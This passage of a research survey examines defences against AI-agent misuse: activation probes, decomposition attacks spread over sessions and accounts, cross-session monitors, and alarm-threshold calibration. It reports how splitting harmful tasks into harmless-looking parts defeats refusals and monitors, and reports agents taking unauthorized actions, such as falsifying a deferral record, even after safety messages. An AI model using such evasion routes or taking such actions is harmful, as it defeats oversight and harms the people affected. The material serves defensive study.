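Results were weaker when the harm did not come from a planted instruction. R-Judge is a collection of agent records labeled safe or unsafe. A direction fitted on all but one of its subject areas and tested on the remaining one had an average AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and 0.80 for Qwen3-32B. The AUROC was about 0.95 on finance but only 0.61 to 0.65 on connected devices, which had few records.

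Wang and colleagues also tried Agent-SafetyBench, in which the agent itself chooses an unsafe action, such as sharing a confidential file outside the company. Even with the direction refitted on labeled examples from that benchmark, AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models and close to chance for the weakest. A more complex classifier that used several layers did no better. They conclude that a planted instruction changes the activations strongly, while an agent's own unsafe tool call produces activations much like those of an ordinary call. There were only about 30 unsafe cases per model, so training on more examples might still reveal a better signal.

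The safety log partly resembles both cases. The user plans the harm, as in MT-AgentRisk, but the agent carries it out through tool calls that resemble honest work.

Das and Fioretto ran a similar test of harm that depends on context. In their insurance scenario, an agent holds a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent. It may discuss the patient's most recent hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history, so whether it should answer the same kind of question depends on who asks and what they ask about. A probe trained on 2,000 openly harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones classified at most 65% of these requests correctly at any layer, and was close to guessing at many layers. Probes trained on the scenario itself reached or came close to 100% at most layers.

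But the retrained probes were specific to their scenarios. The direction for the insurance scenario was nearly at right angles to the direction for a scenario about scheduling an interview. Llorente-Saguer's results showed that two very different directions can still separate the same examples, so the angle alone doesn't prove that a probe for one scenario would fail on the other.

Das and Fioretto also trained their multi-turn probe on decomposition attacks from Fractured SORRY-Bench, which splits harmful questions into innocuous ones. They used 450 attacks and 450 harmless conversations, training on 60% of each. On all six models they tested, accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. These conversations don't involve tools, but they are closer than most ASEval cases to harm split into harmless-looking pieces.

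The probe did worse here than on the insurance conversations, where it caught every attack within three turns. Das and Fioretto suggest that one direction may not be enough for a benchmark covering subjects as different as hate speech and unqualified medical advice, and they propose a separate probe for each kind of harm. Accuracy of 90% would also be too low for an alarm on a busy service. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, this means the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to 20%.

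## When the pieces go to separate sessions

DART can add up an agent's drift towards harm only within one conversation. If a user opens a new session for each request, the total starts from zero each time.

### The same tasks whole and in parts

*DecompBench* tests agents under these conditions. To make its 253 tasks divisible, Kothamasu and colleagues wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph showing which steps of a harmful task depend on the results of others. They then filled in the templates with actions that the test environment supports, such as querying a database or posting a message. The tasks divide into six parts on average.

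The benchmark first appeared in June 2026, and the researchers have since updated it. The current version tests seven agents in two ways. An agent either gets the whole task in one message or gets the parts in order, with the conversation history cleared after each part. Files and databases keep their changes, so later parts can build on earlier ones.

An attack succeeds only if every check for the harmful result passes. About three quarters of the checks use fixed rules, and a language model helps judge the rest. The agent counts as refusing a task if it declines all or any part of it. The table shows percentages of tasks.

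| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but 6% to 17% of the divided ones. Their success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks in either form, so dividing them made less difference.

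Guard models label about 97% of the separate parts harmless, but a filter that flags the other 3% can interrupt a larger share of tasks because each task has several parts. If the flags were independent, about 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶) would contain at least one. The paper gives no flag or refusal rate for ordinary office tasks, so some of these flags and refusals may be false alarms that occurred on harmful tasks by chance.

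In most of the remaining failures, the agent tried the task and made a mistake. Refusals account for 3% to 32% of the divided tasks that an agent didn't complete, depending on the agent. One agent had to add forged records that blended in with real ones, but it copied ID numbers from existing rows, which made the forgeries easy to spot. With GPT-5-mini, 57% of the failures caused by mistakes began in the last third of the parts, after much of the work was done. These mistakes offer little lasting protection, because more capable agents should make fewer of them.

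But greater capability didn't always help in this test. GPT-5.6-sol's completion rate on divided tasks was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, although its refusal rate was only 11 points higher. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the larger models' failures to overthinking.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker would gain anything by dividing the tasks. They gave the undivided tasks to a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed. It refused nothing, but it completed none of the 253 tasks and passed only 5.9% of the checks. The attacker therefore needs a more capable model. This control covers only one small model, however. GLM-5.3 also has public weights, and a version of it with its refusals removed might complete many of the undivided tasks.

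### Why agents refuse more often in MT-AgentRisk

Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk as well. The table shows refusal rates in percent.

| Agent | DecompBench, whole | DecompBench, divided | MT-AgentRisk, one turn | MT-AgentRisk, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 24.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 54.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 20.3 | 7.4 |

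The agents refused DecompBench's whole tasks more often than MT-AgentRisk's. When the tasks were divided, they refused about 2% to 6% of DecompBench's, compared with 7% to 24% of MT-AgentRisk's. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that the parts of DecompBench's tasks contain less of the harmful signal. This fits the large share of disguised tasks in MT-AgentRisk, in which a single turn can still reveal the purpose. A defense that does well on MT-AgentRisk may be reacting to such turns.

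The agents also had less context in DecompBench, which clears the history between parts. MT-AgentRisk's turns form one conversation, so an agent can compare each request with the earlier ones. The comparison between the benchmarks can't separate these two explanations. Running DecompBench's parts in a single conversation would help separate them, and would also be a good test for a probe.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, made a similar comparison with the pieces held constant. They divided two harmful tasks by hand and gave the pieces to nine models in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. They counted an attack as successful if the combined results met at least half of the task's criteria. The average success rate was 18.7% in a single message, 26% over several turns and 37.4% in separate sessions, and refusals made up a progressively smaller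 share of the failures. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase, and two tasks are a small sample, but removing the conversation history seems to make an agent easier to misuse even when the wording of the pieces stays the same.

### What activations can't distinguish

Suppose the employee in the safety-log example sends the last request, to delete the old copies from the folder, in a separate session. Another employee, who has done nothing wrong and wants to free disk space, sends the same request about a folder with the same contents. The agent has the same standing instructions in both sessions.

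An activation is a fixed function of the model's weights and the context, so the two sessions produce the same activations at every token of the request, whatever the employees intend. The agent's replies may differ because models sample words partly at random, but the sampling doesn't depend on intent. A probe gives both requests the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither. If 1,000 people send this context and one of them is hiding a false record, an alarm that catches that person also interrupts the other 999.

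Neither more training data nor a better probe can change this. Circuit breakers change the function that turns the context into activations, but the new function still maps identical contexts to identical activations. The same is true of steering that depends only on the activations.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a paper mainly about whether probe scores make usable alarms, states the general result as Proposition 2. Let O be everything a monitor could observe at a given moment, A = f(O) the model's activations, and Y whether the case is harmful. Then

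I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left side is the information about harm that the activations add once O is known. It is zero because O determines the activations. The proposition's other claim is that the best possible rule for reading O makes errors no more often than the best possible rule for reading A. This holds because any rule h that reads activations can be rewritten as h(f(O)), which is a rule that reads O.

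For the deletion request, O consists of the standing instructions, the request and the folder listing. None of these reveals the false date, which the agent entered in another session, and the activations can't reveal it either.

### What the limit leaves open

The proposition compares the best possible rules, and every real text monitor falls short of that standard. A text monitor might overlook an inspection certificate dated May that the agent read forty messages earlier, while a probe picks up its effect on the activations. Within one session, the context may hold all the evidence a defense needs, and a probe may extract it with far fewer resources than a second language model would use. Gao notes that any such reduction has to be measured separately, for example by comparing the two methods with equal resources.

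The result also assumes that O includes everything the model used to compute its activations. The guard models in the AgentHazard tests, for example, received less than that.

Files can carry evidence from one session to the next. If a new session begins with the request to save the working sheet over the log, the agent may open the sheet and find the original date beside the corrected one. That conflict is then in the context, and a probe could in principle learn to detect it. If the session begins with the deletion request instead, the probe would have no such conflict to detect unless the agent opened the old copies.

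Real attackers also rarely send exactly the same words as honest users, and small differences might reveal them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, looked for such differences in Llama-3-8B's activations. They took questions that safety-trained models refuse, split them into innocuous subquestions, and plotted the activations in two dimensions. Jailbreak prompts fell near the refused questions, but most of the subquestions fell near harmless questions, and splitting a question more finely made its subquestions look more harmless. A two-dimensional plot may not show a direction that separates the groups, so this doesn't rule out a useful probe.

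The researchers also measured how well a text-reading guard model separated harmful from harmless requests when it saw one request at a time. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 on divided requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The individual pieces evidently differed in some detectable way, but the harmful and harmless ones came from different sets of questions, so part of the difference may have been topic.

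### The same limit for a whole service

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor that reads every request from every account could stop divided attacks when the service can't tell which accounts belong together.

They compare two possible worlds. In both, three accounts request pieces A, B and C, with the same wording and timing. In one world the account holders combine the answers into something harmful, and in the other they are strangers. The service receives identical data in both, so it can't distinguish the two worlds. Their Proposition 3 extends this to any signal the service computes from the requests, and they list activations as an example.

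A service can still block some requests and accept the false alarms. Suppose ten honest users ask for the same thing as the least common piece of an attack, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs. Blocking each of these 11 requests with probability r stops the attack with probability r and blocks 10r honest requests on average. If the service is willing to block an average of B honest requests, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

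max(0, 1 − B/10).

A defense that blocked two honest requests on average would therefore leave the attack with an 80% chance of success, assuming the attacker tries each piece only once.

Defense is easier if honest users return under accounts that the service recognizes while the attacker uses new ones. In the researchers' data, the service could then stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests that matched a piece of an attack. When honest users also came through new accounts, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5% of those requests. But this advantage depends on the attacker giving up after one attempt. The attacker's calculated success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

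Sun and colleagues also tested eight real monitors on the pieces of 91 synthetic programming tasks and on 11,393 matching harmless requests. The monitors separated the two groups about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54. Five had scored above 0.97 until the researchers removed a 162-character opening that their own method had added to every harmless request. Most of the monitors could still distinguish the pieces from unrelated requests, so their scores reflected what a request was for but not what the user would do with the answer.

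The researchers then required each monitor to block at most 1% of matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every monitor within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt, and all of them by the second, when the kinds of task were new to the monitors and the traffic contained many matching harmless requests. When there were only as many matching harmless requests as attack requests, the best monitor cut first-attempt success to 40%. The results therefore depend on how common the pieces are in ordinary work, and the requests in the safety-log example would be very common.

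### Records for each user

If one person uses the same account throughout, the service can reconnect the pieces by keeping a record. Brown and colleagues tested a buffer that holds up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests. A guard model scores each request, and a language model reads the buffer and judges the user. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller trained guard as the judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

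A simpler record of the most recent requests failed when attackers mixed in many harmless ones, which pushed the important pieces out. The buffer resisted this better, but mixing in harmless requests still raised its false-positive rate considerably. A probe could supply the suspicion scores with little extra computation, but it wouldn't help with pieces that look entirely ordinary, because they would score too low to enter the buffer. For example, an office worker with 400 past requests would probably have 30 that look more suspicious than a request to add a column.

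Keeping the full log of every session has a different drawback. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a monitor that read that log caught 5 of 12 attacks that were invisible in any single session. It missed 6 others that a monitor reading one session at a time had flagged, because the rest of the log diluted the evidence.

Isak and Dressman's proposed defense, Magnet, records what each session produced instead of how suspicious it looked. Experts first list the components an attack requires. A language model marks which components appear in the agent's output, and the service adds them to a list for that user. The service raises an alarm when the user's list includes a set share of any one attack's components. It doesn't add repeated or unrelated material, so harmless requests can't push a component off the list.

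In a test with 336 cases, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. The reported scores imply that about 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct. If half of the cases were harmless, Magnet flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones.

Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have broken down into components in advance. Office fraud might also require components that nearly everyone accumulates. Magnet never removes components from a user's list, so a worker who corrects a date in January and deletes old files in June would have two components of a falsified log.

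### Looking across accounts

A per-user record fails when the pieces come from several accounts. Sun and colleagues showed this using a monitor that had exact information about what each request provided. Attackers who used new accounts always succeeded when the monitor kept a separate record for each account. Keeping one record for everybody stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matching harmless requests in the main test.

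In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) look for similarities between the pieces instead. Their monitor groups conversations from all users by content. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together. To test the monitor, the researchers hid cyberattacks that were spread over several agent contexts among harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

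| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Attacks caught, grouped | Harmless conversations blocked, grouped | Attacks caught, one at a time | Harmless conversations blocked, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped at both ratios and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But a real service may have thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Their method also needs pieces that resemble one another and raise at least some suspicion, whereas the pieces of the safety-log task resemble other users' office work more than they resemble each other.

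In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the first of these problems by training a small model to find past requests that serve the same hidden goal, even when the topics and wording differ. The model found these requests better than much larger general-purpose search models did. For some goals, however, the requests contain nothing to match on, because two strangers' requests can fit together as well as two from one attacker.

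### The 2025 espionage campaign

A state-sponsored group carried out a real attack of this kind, the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's November 2025 report. The attackers' software, which ran outside the model, tracked progress and combined results from many sessions. No single session needed to contain the whole plan, so the activations in any one session may have held little evidence of it.

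Anthropic reports that the operation's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests at several per second, a rate no human operator could match. This evidence came from the pattern of use across requests, which a probe on one context doesn't measure. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them.

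The case shows that a company can sometimes reconnect the pieces, but it doesn't show how reliably. The report doesn't explain how the attackers spread their work across accounts or which system raised the first alarm. An employee who falsifies one log in three short sessions would produce no unusual volume of requests. Anthropic also notes that it could see only how its own model, Claude, was used. If the attackers had sent some of the tasks to another company's model, Anthropic's records would not have included them.

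### What the records cost

Reconnecting the pieces means keeping data about people who have done nothing wrong. The designs differ in how much they keep.

| Design | What the service keeps | What connects the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Each user's most suspicious requests | The account |
| Magnet | A list of components for each user | The account |
| Grouping | Conversations from many users | Similar content |
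| *TwinGate* (2026) | The history of all requests | Similar intent |

*TwinGate* assumes that the service has no reliable information about who sent a request. It compares each request with everyone's past requests, so it may not be better for privacy even though it doesn't need to know who the sender is. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, it also blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests at settings that let through enough of the matching harmless requests.

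A list of components reveals less about a user than stored conversations do, but it can still connect work that the user did months apart. Deleting records after a month would reduce the intrusion, but an attacker could then wait for the records to be deleted before continuing.

Stronger identity checks would make it harder to switch accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point to rules that require banks to verify customers, and note that opening many accounts takes money and effort. But the checks would also exclude honest people who can't or don't want to prove who they are. They wouldn't connect pieces sent to different companies unless the companies shared their records, which would expose users' work to more organizations.

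### Checking the accumulated result

Isak and Dressman contrast attacks that leave their result where the defender can inspect it with attacks in which the user takes harmless-looking answers away and combines them elsewhere. A falsified safety log, for example, stays in the company's own folder, so the company could compare it with a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. The comparison would reveal the changed date no matter how many sessions, accounts or models had contributed to the change. Someone would still have to check the date against the inspection certificate to know whether the change was an honest correction.

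Such reviews can fail too. Isak and Dressman cite MOSAIC-Bench, in which coding agents introduced security flaws by completing a series of harmless-looking tasks. Language models that reviewed the resulting code changes approved about a quarter of the flawed ones.

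## From a good score to a harmful action stopped

Comparing a log with its backup reveals a false date only after the agent has entered it. To stop the false entry, an operator needs an alarm that fires in time without interrupting too many harmless runs, and a response that changes what the agent does next, but a probe's AUROC measures none of these things.

### How false alarms add up over a run

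Suppose a probe checks every step of a harmless run and has a probability p of raising a false alarm at each one. If the steps are independent, it stays silent through all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As with unsafe replies over a conversation, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows the result when p is 5%.

| Steps in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
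|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs flagged | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

Real steps aren't independent, because each activation depends on everything earlier in the context. If an agent reads a malware report, the report may raise the scores of all later steps. Gao's Proposition 1 shows that for n steps, each with false alarm rate p, the rate per run ranges from p, if false alarms always occur together, to np, if no two ever occur in the same run. For ten steps at 5% each, the rate per run could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so an operator can't work out from the rate per step alone how many runs the alarm will interrupt.

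To fix this, the operator can set the threshold on whole runs, by taking the highest score from each of a set of harmless runs and picking a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This accounts for any dependence between steps. Iris, for example, uses thresholds set per trace.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) follows the same principle and counts a safe sequence with any alarms as one false alarm. In one version of the method, k of the n safe sequences used for calibration may exceed the threshold, as long as (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target rate. With 100 sequences and a target of 5%, k can be at most 4. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets, though a particular set may give a higher rate. In tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, this single threshold was competitive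 with methods that model the scores at each step separately, and raised alarms earlier.

A threshold set this way still applies only to runs like those used to set it. If steps were independent, a threshold that flags 5% of ten-step runs would flag 23% of fifty-step runs.

Setting thresholds per run also works for monitors that accumulate evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for accidental agent failures. It adds up small deviations from normal behavior in a running total that can't fall below zero, and its threshold comes from complete healthy runs. The floor at zero prevents a problem that occurred with DART's plain direction, where a long harmless stretch built up a negative total that hid a later attack.

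### A high AUROC and no detections

Gao audited activation monitors in four settings to see whether they would make usable alarms. In the AgentDojo setting, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction. Before the agent's next action, the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out the instruction.

Gao ran each case ten times because the agent's behavior varies between attempts. A case counts as caught if the monitor raises an alarm on any attempt in which the agent carried out the instruction, and as flagged by mistake if it raises one on any attempt in which the agent didn't. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one harmless attempt and 38 had at least one harmful one, so 31 cases appear in both groups.

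The table compares three monitors that read activations with one that reads only text. The text monitor combines word patterns, information about the tools and three forecasts from a larger language model.

| Monitor | Caught, 5% setting | Flagged by mistake, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting | Flagged by mistake, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
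| Probe on the last token | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text and last-token probe | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Probe on the average activation | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

The probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, the highest of the four, yet it caught nothing at the 5% setting. To see how this can happen, suppose 8 of 100 harmless runs score above every harmful run and the other 92 score below every harmful run. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags at most five harmless runs has to be higher than every harmful run's score.

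At the 10% setting, the other three monitors flagged 19% to 20% of the harmless cases. If the test cases had resembled the cases used to set the threshold, the last-token probe would have had a 0.17% chance of flagging so many. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the scores evidently shifted between them. The same could happen whenever an operator's users start giving their agents new kinds of work.

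These results cover one small model, one kind of attack and one moment in each run. Treating ten attempts as one case suits a system that may retry a task, but it gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm than it would have if each task ran once. With one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting and the combined monitor caught 2. At the 10% setting, the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the ten attempts was used, so the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance and therefore labels the test insufficient. Even the result of 0 out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8% (at 95% confidence).

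### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 harmless cases

Suppose an operator uses the highest score among m harmless runs as the threshold. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all harmless runs exceed it. That can happen only if all m runs came from the lowest-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. This bound is 5.1% with 58 runs and 4.8% with 59. The operator therefore needs at least 59 harmless runs to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%.

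| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs needed | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |

The runs have to be independent, so fifty steps from one run, or ten attempts at one task, count as one run. They also have to resemble the runs the alarm will monitor. Meeting the minimum number of runs does not show how much harm the alarm will catch.

With 100 harmless runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, Schirmer and colleagues' average guarantee allows four runs to exceed the threshold, while Gao's stricter rule allows only one. Gao's rule gives more confidence that the limit will hold, but its higher threshold misses more attacks.

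Gao's fourth setting, a set of tasks for web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but no threshold could be certified even at 10%. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which makes its record of no false alarms meaningless.

Text-based monitors have the same difficulty. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that warn when an agent is about to fail its task. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 trained monitors raised no alarm on any test run, because too many successful runs had reached the highest risk level. But on one of the four benchmarks, a monitor caught 84% of failures while flagging 9% of successful runs.

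### Where activations helped

Activations improved detection in the audit's other two settings, which involve single requests. One uses the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. In the other, the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. The table shows the percentage of positive cases caught.

| Setting | Text only, 5% setting | Text and activations, 5% setting | Text only, 10% setting | Text and activations, 10% setting |
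|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 37.8 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 74.2 |
| Coming refusals | 61.3 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 78.2 |

The combined monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets in both settings. The gain on high-stakes conversations may partly reflect a weak baseline, since the text monitor there used only word patterns. The refusal monitor was compared with a stronger baseline that included a larger model's forecasts. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appear in the training data, but without them the gain at the 5% setting was still 8 percentage points. None of the monitors caught 80% of cases at both settings, the level Gao had required for a usable alarm.

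Choosing probes by AUROC may also select the wrong ones. In another experiment on refusals, Gao trained the probe to rank well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals (81.1% instead of 77.8%) and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection much worse, so the method isn't reliable yet.

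### Reading the acting model or rereading the transcript

The gains over text monitors could come from information in the acting model's computations or from a better reader. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) separate the two by using the same model as the reader in every condition.

Their monitor is a small set of extra weights that switches on after the model has answered. It uses the model's stored computations to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model would have answered differently without a hint from the user. One version uses the original computations. Three others each use new computations, which the same model produces when it processes a paraphrase of the conversation, the same text packed into one message, or an exact copy introduced as a replay. The researchers trained each version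 separately to predict what the model did in the original run.

In the main task, four models judged whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, and a user's hint could sway them. Monitors with the original computations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The best alternative was only 0.004 to 0.014 lower. In a second task, an agent reviewed a code change that came with a planted instruction to accept it. The original computations added about 0.01 on both models tested.

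Rereading the transcript therefore recovered nearly everything. The original computations helped more in cases where paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference. Oldfield and colleagues tested only two-way choices without written reasoning, so the advantage of using the original computations could be larger or smaller in a long agent run.

For an operator, the main advantage of reading the acting model's activations is therefore still that it takes little extra compute. The study gives little reason to expect the original activations to reveal an attack that the same model couldn't detect by rereading the transcript. It didn't test whether a smaller or different model could do as well.

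### Whether a warning changes what the agent does

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works. With DART's reminder, for example, many attacks still succeeded after the monitor had flagged them. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety message by adding it at fixed points in every run, so the results don't depend on the quality of a detector.

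They wrote 192 office tasks in 42 fields, each with a risky and a harmless version. In one task, the agent keeps aircraft records, and its written policy allows it to mark a defect as deferred only after a signed page arrives. In both versions, the user asks for a report on open defects. The risky version adds a request to mark a cargo-door defect as deferred before the page arrives, while the harmless version adds a request for a permitted log entry. The false record resembles the one in the safety-log example, but here a written rule forbids it and the user asks for it in a single request.

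The researchers paused each run at two points before the extra action and continued it twice from the same state. One continuation began with a neutral reminder to review the remaining work, and the other with an instruction to check for harm and missing permission, stop any unsafe action and carry on with legitimate work. Half of the runs also contained a jailbreak text, and the other half contained harmless filler instead.

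The table gives percentages for eight models. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the outcome counts in the paper. "Persisted" means the agent took the unauthorized action after both messages. "Spoiled" means it completed a harmless task after the neutral reminder but not after the safety message.

| Model | Unauthorized action, neutral reminder | Unauthorized action, safety message | Persisted | Harmless tasks spoiled |
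|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 88.3 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9 | 33.9 | 28.9 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.5 | 17.6 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 27.0 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 18.9 | 17.6 | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The unauthorized action persisted in 1.0% to 85.7% of cases, but these figures also depend on how often each model took the action after the neutral reminder. Qwen3.6-27B has the lowest figure partly because it rarely did so. The first two columns show the message's effect more directly. The message greatly reduced unauthorized actions on some models, made almost no difference on Mistral-Small-24B, and was followed by more of them on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

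The last column is also easy to misread, because any change of wording can alter how a run turns out. After the safety message, Mistral-Small-24B failed 98 harmless tasks that it otherwise completed, but it also completed 99 that it otherwise failed, so its total hardly changed. Qwen3.5-9B had a net loss, completing 369 of 748 harmless tasks with the message and 417 without it.

The jailbreak text doesn't explain all the persistence, despite the paper's title. On Mistral-Small-24B, the action persisted in 50 cases with the text and 7 without it. On Qwen3-14B, it persisted slightly more often without the text.

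### Where in the model the message takes effect

Wang, Jian and colleagues also looked for the layers through which the safety message influences the next action. They copied the last token's activation from the run with the safety message into the run with the neutral reminder, one layer at a time. They measured how much this changed the model's scores for possible next tokens.

Copying had almost no effect in the early and middle layers. In all eight models the effect peaked in the last 5% of the network, although its size varied more than thirtyfold. This is partly because the layers after an early copy still attend to the neutral reminder in earlier tokens and can dilute the change, while few layers remain to do so after a copy near the output.

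The late activations had some influence on actions. The researchers took cases in which the two messages led to different first tool calls and the agent completed the legitimate work only after the safety message. Copying the late activation produced the safety run's call in 33% to 75% of these cases, depending on the model. A random change of the same size did so in 22% to 40%. Each model contributed at most 20 cases, and most of the individual comparisons are too small to rule out chance.

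The size of the late effect only weakly predicted how the whole run would end. The best AUROC for any model was 0.70 for unauthorized actions that persisted and 0.78 for spoiled harmless tasks, and for several models the prediction was close to chance. An operator would learn more by testing the message on the model in question.

### The cost of intervening

The value of an alarm depends on how often the response helps and how often it does damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for agents that fail their tasks by accident. If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then

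change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

On a difficult household benchmark, p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, close to the pilot result of 4.7. If only half the runs had been failing, the same intervention would have lowered the success rate by 22 points.

The failure detector in these experiments was a small language model with an AUROC of 0.94. But undoing the agent's last step after each alarm lowered one model's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to 38%, and adding a warning lowered it by a similar amount. Two other models' success rates fell much less with the same detector, so the outcome depended mostly on how the agent responded to interruptions.

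Misuse is much rarer than failure, which makes damage to harmless runs more important. Suppose the imaginary service's alarm catches 15 of its 20 harmful runs a day, and a reminder stops the agent in 60% of those 15, preventing nine attacks. If the alarm also flags 1% of the 100,000 harmless runs and the reminder spoils 5% of those flagged, 50 people lose their work. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad the nine attacks would have been.

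### Reminding, steering and blocking

A reminder is the mildest response because the agent can ignore it and continue, whether the warning is mistaken or correct. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings with an execution gate, which blocks an action until the agent proposes an acceptable one. In both cases a language model predicted the action's consequences. The table shows changes relative to unguarded agents on a benchmark of digital office work, in points on a 100-point scale.

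| Model | Safety, warning | Safety, gate | Task completion, warning | Task completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.4 | +8.3 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +0.6 | +2.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −1.9 | +10.1 | −1.5 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +2.6 | +5.8 | −6.5 | −4.7 |

Agents that asked for a prediction changed their action about nine times out of ten, but at most a fifth of the cases assessed became safer. The gate improved safety for every model in this setting, though it used about six times as many tokens as an unguarded agent. On simulated household tasks, it raised the rate of confirmed safe completion for only one of the four models.

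Steering lies between a reminder and a gate. It acts on the model's computations, so the agent can't simply ignore it the way it can ignore a message, and it doesn't put malicious text back into the context. But the steering that Luo and colleagues tested also caused 13% to 28% of the outputs after an alarm to collapse, so a false alarm could damage work that a reminder would have left intact.

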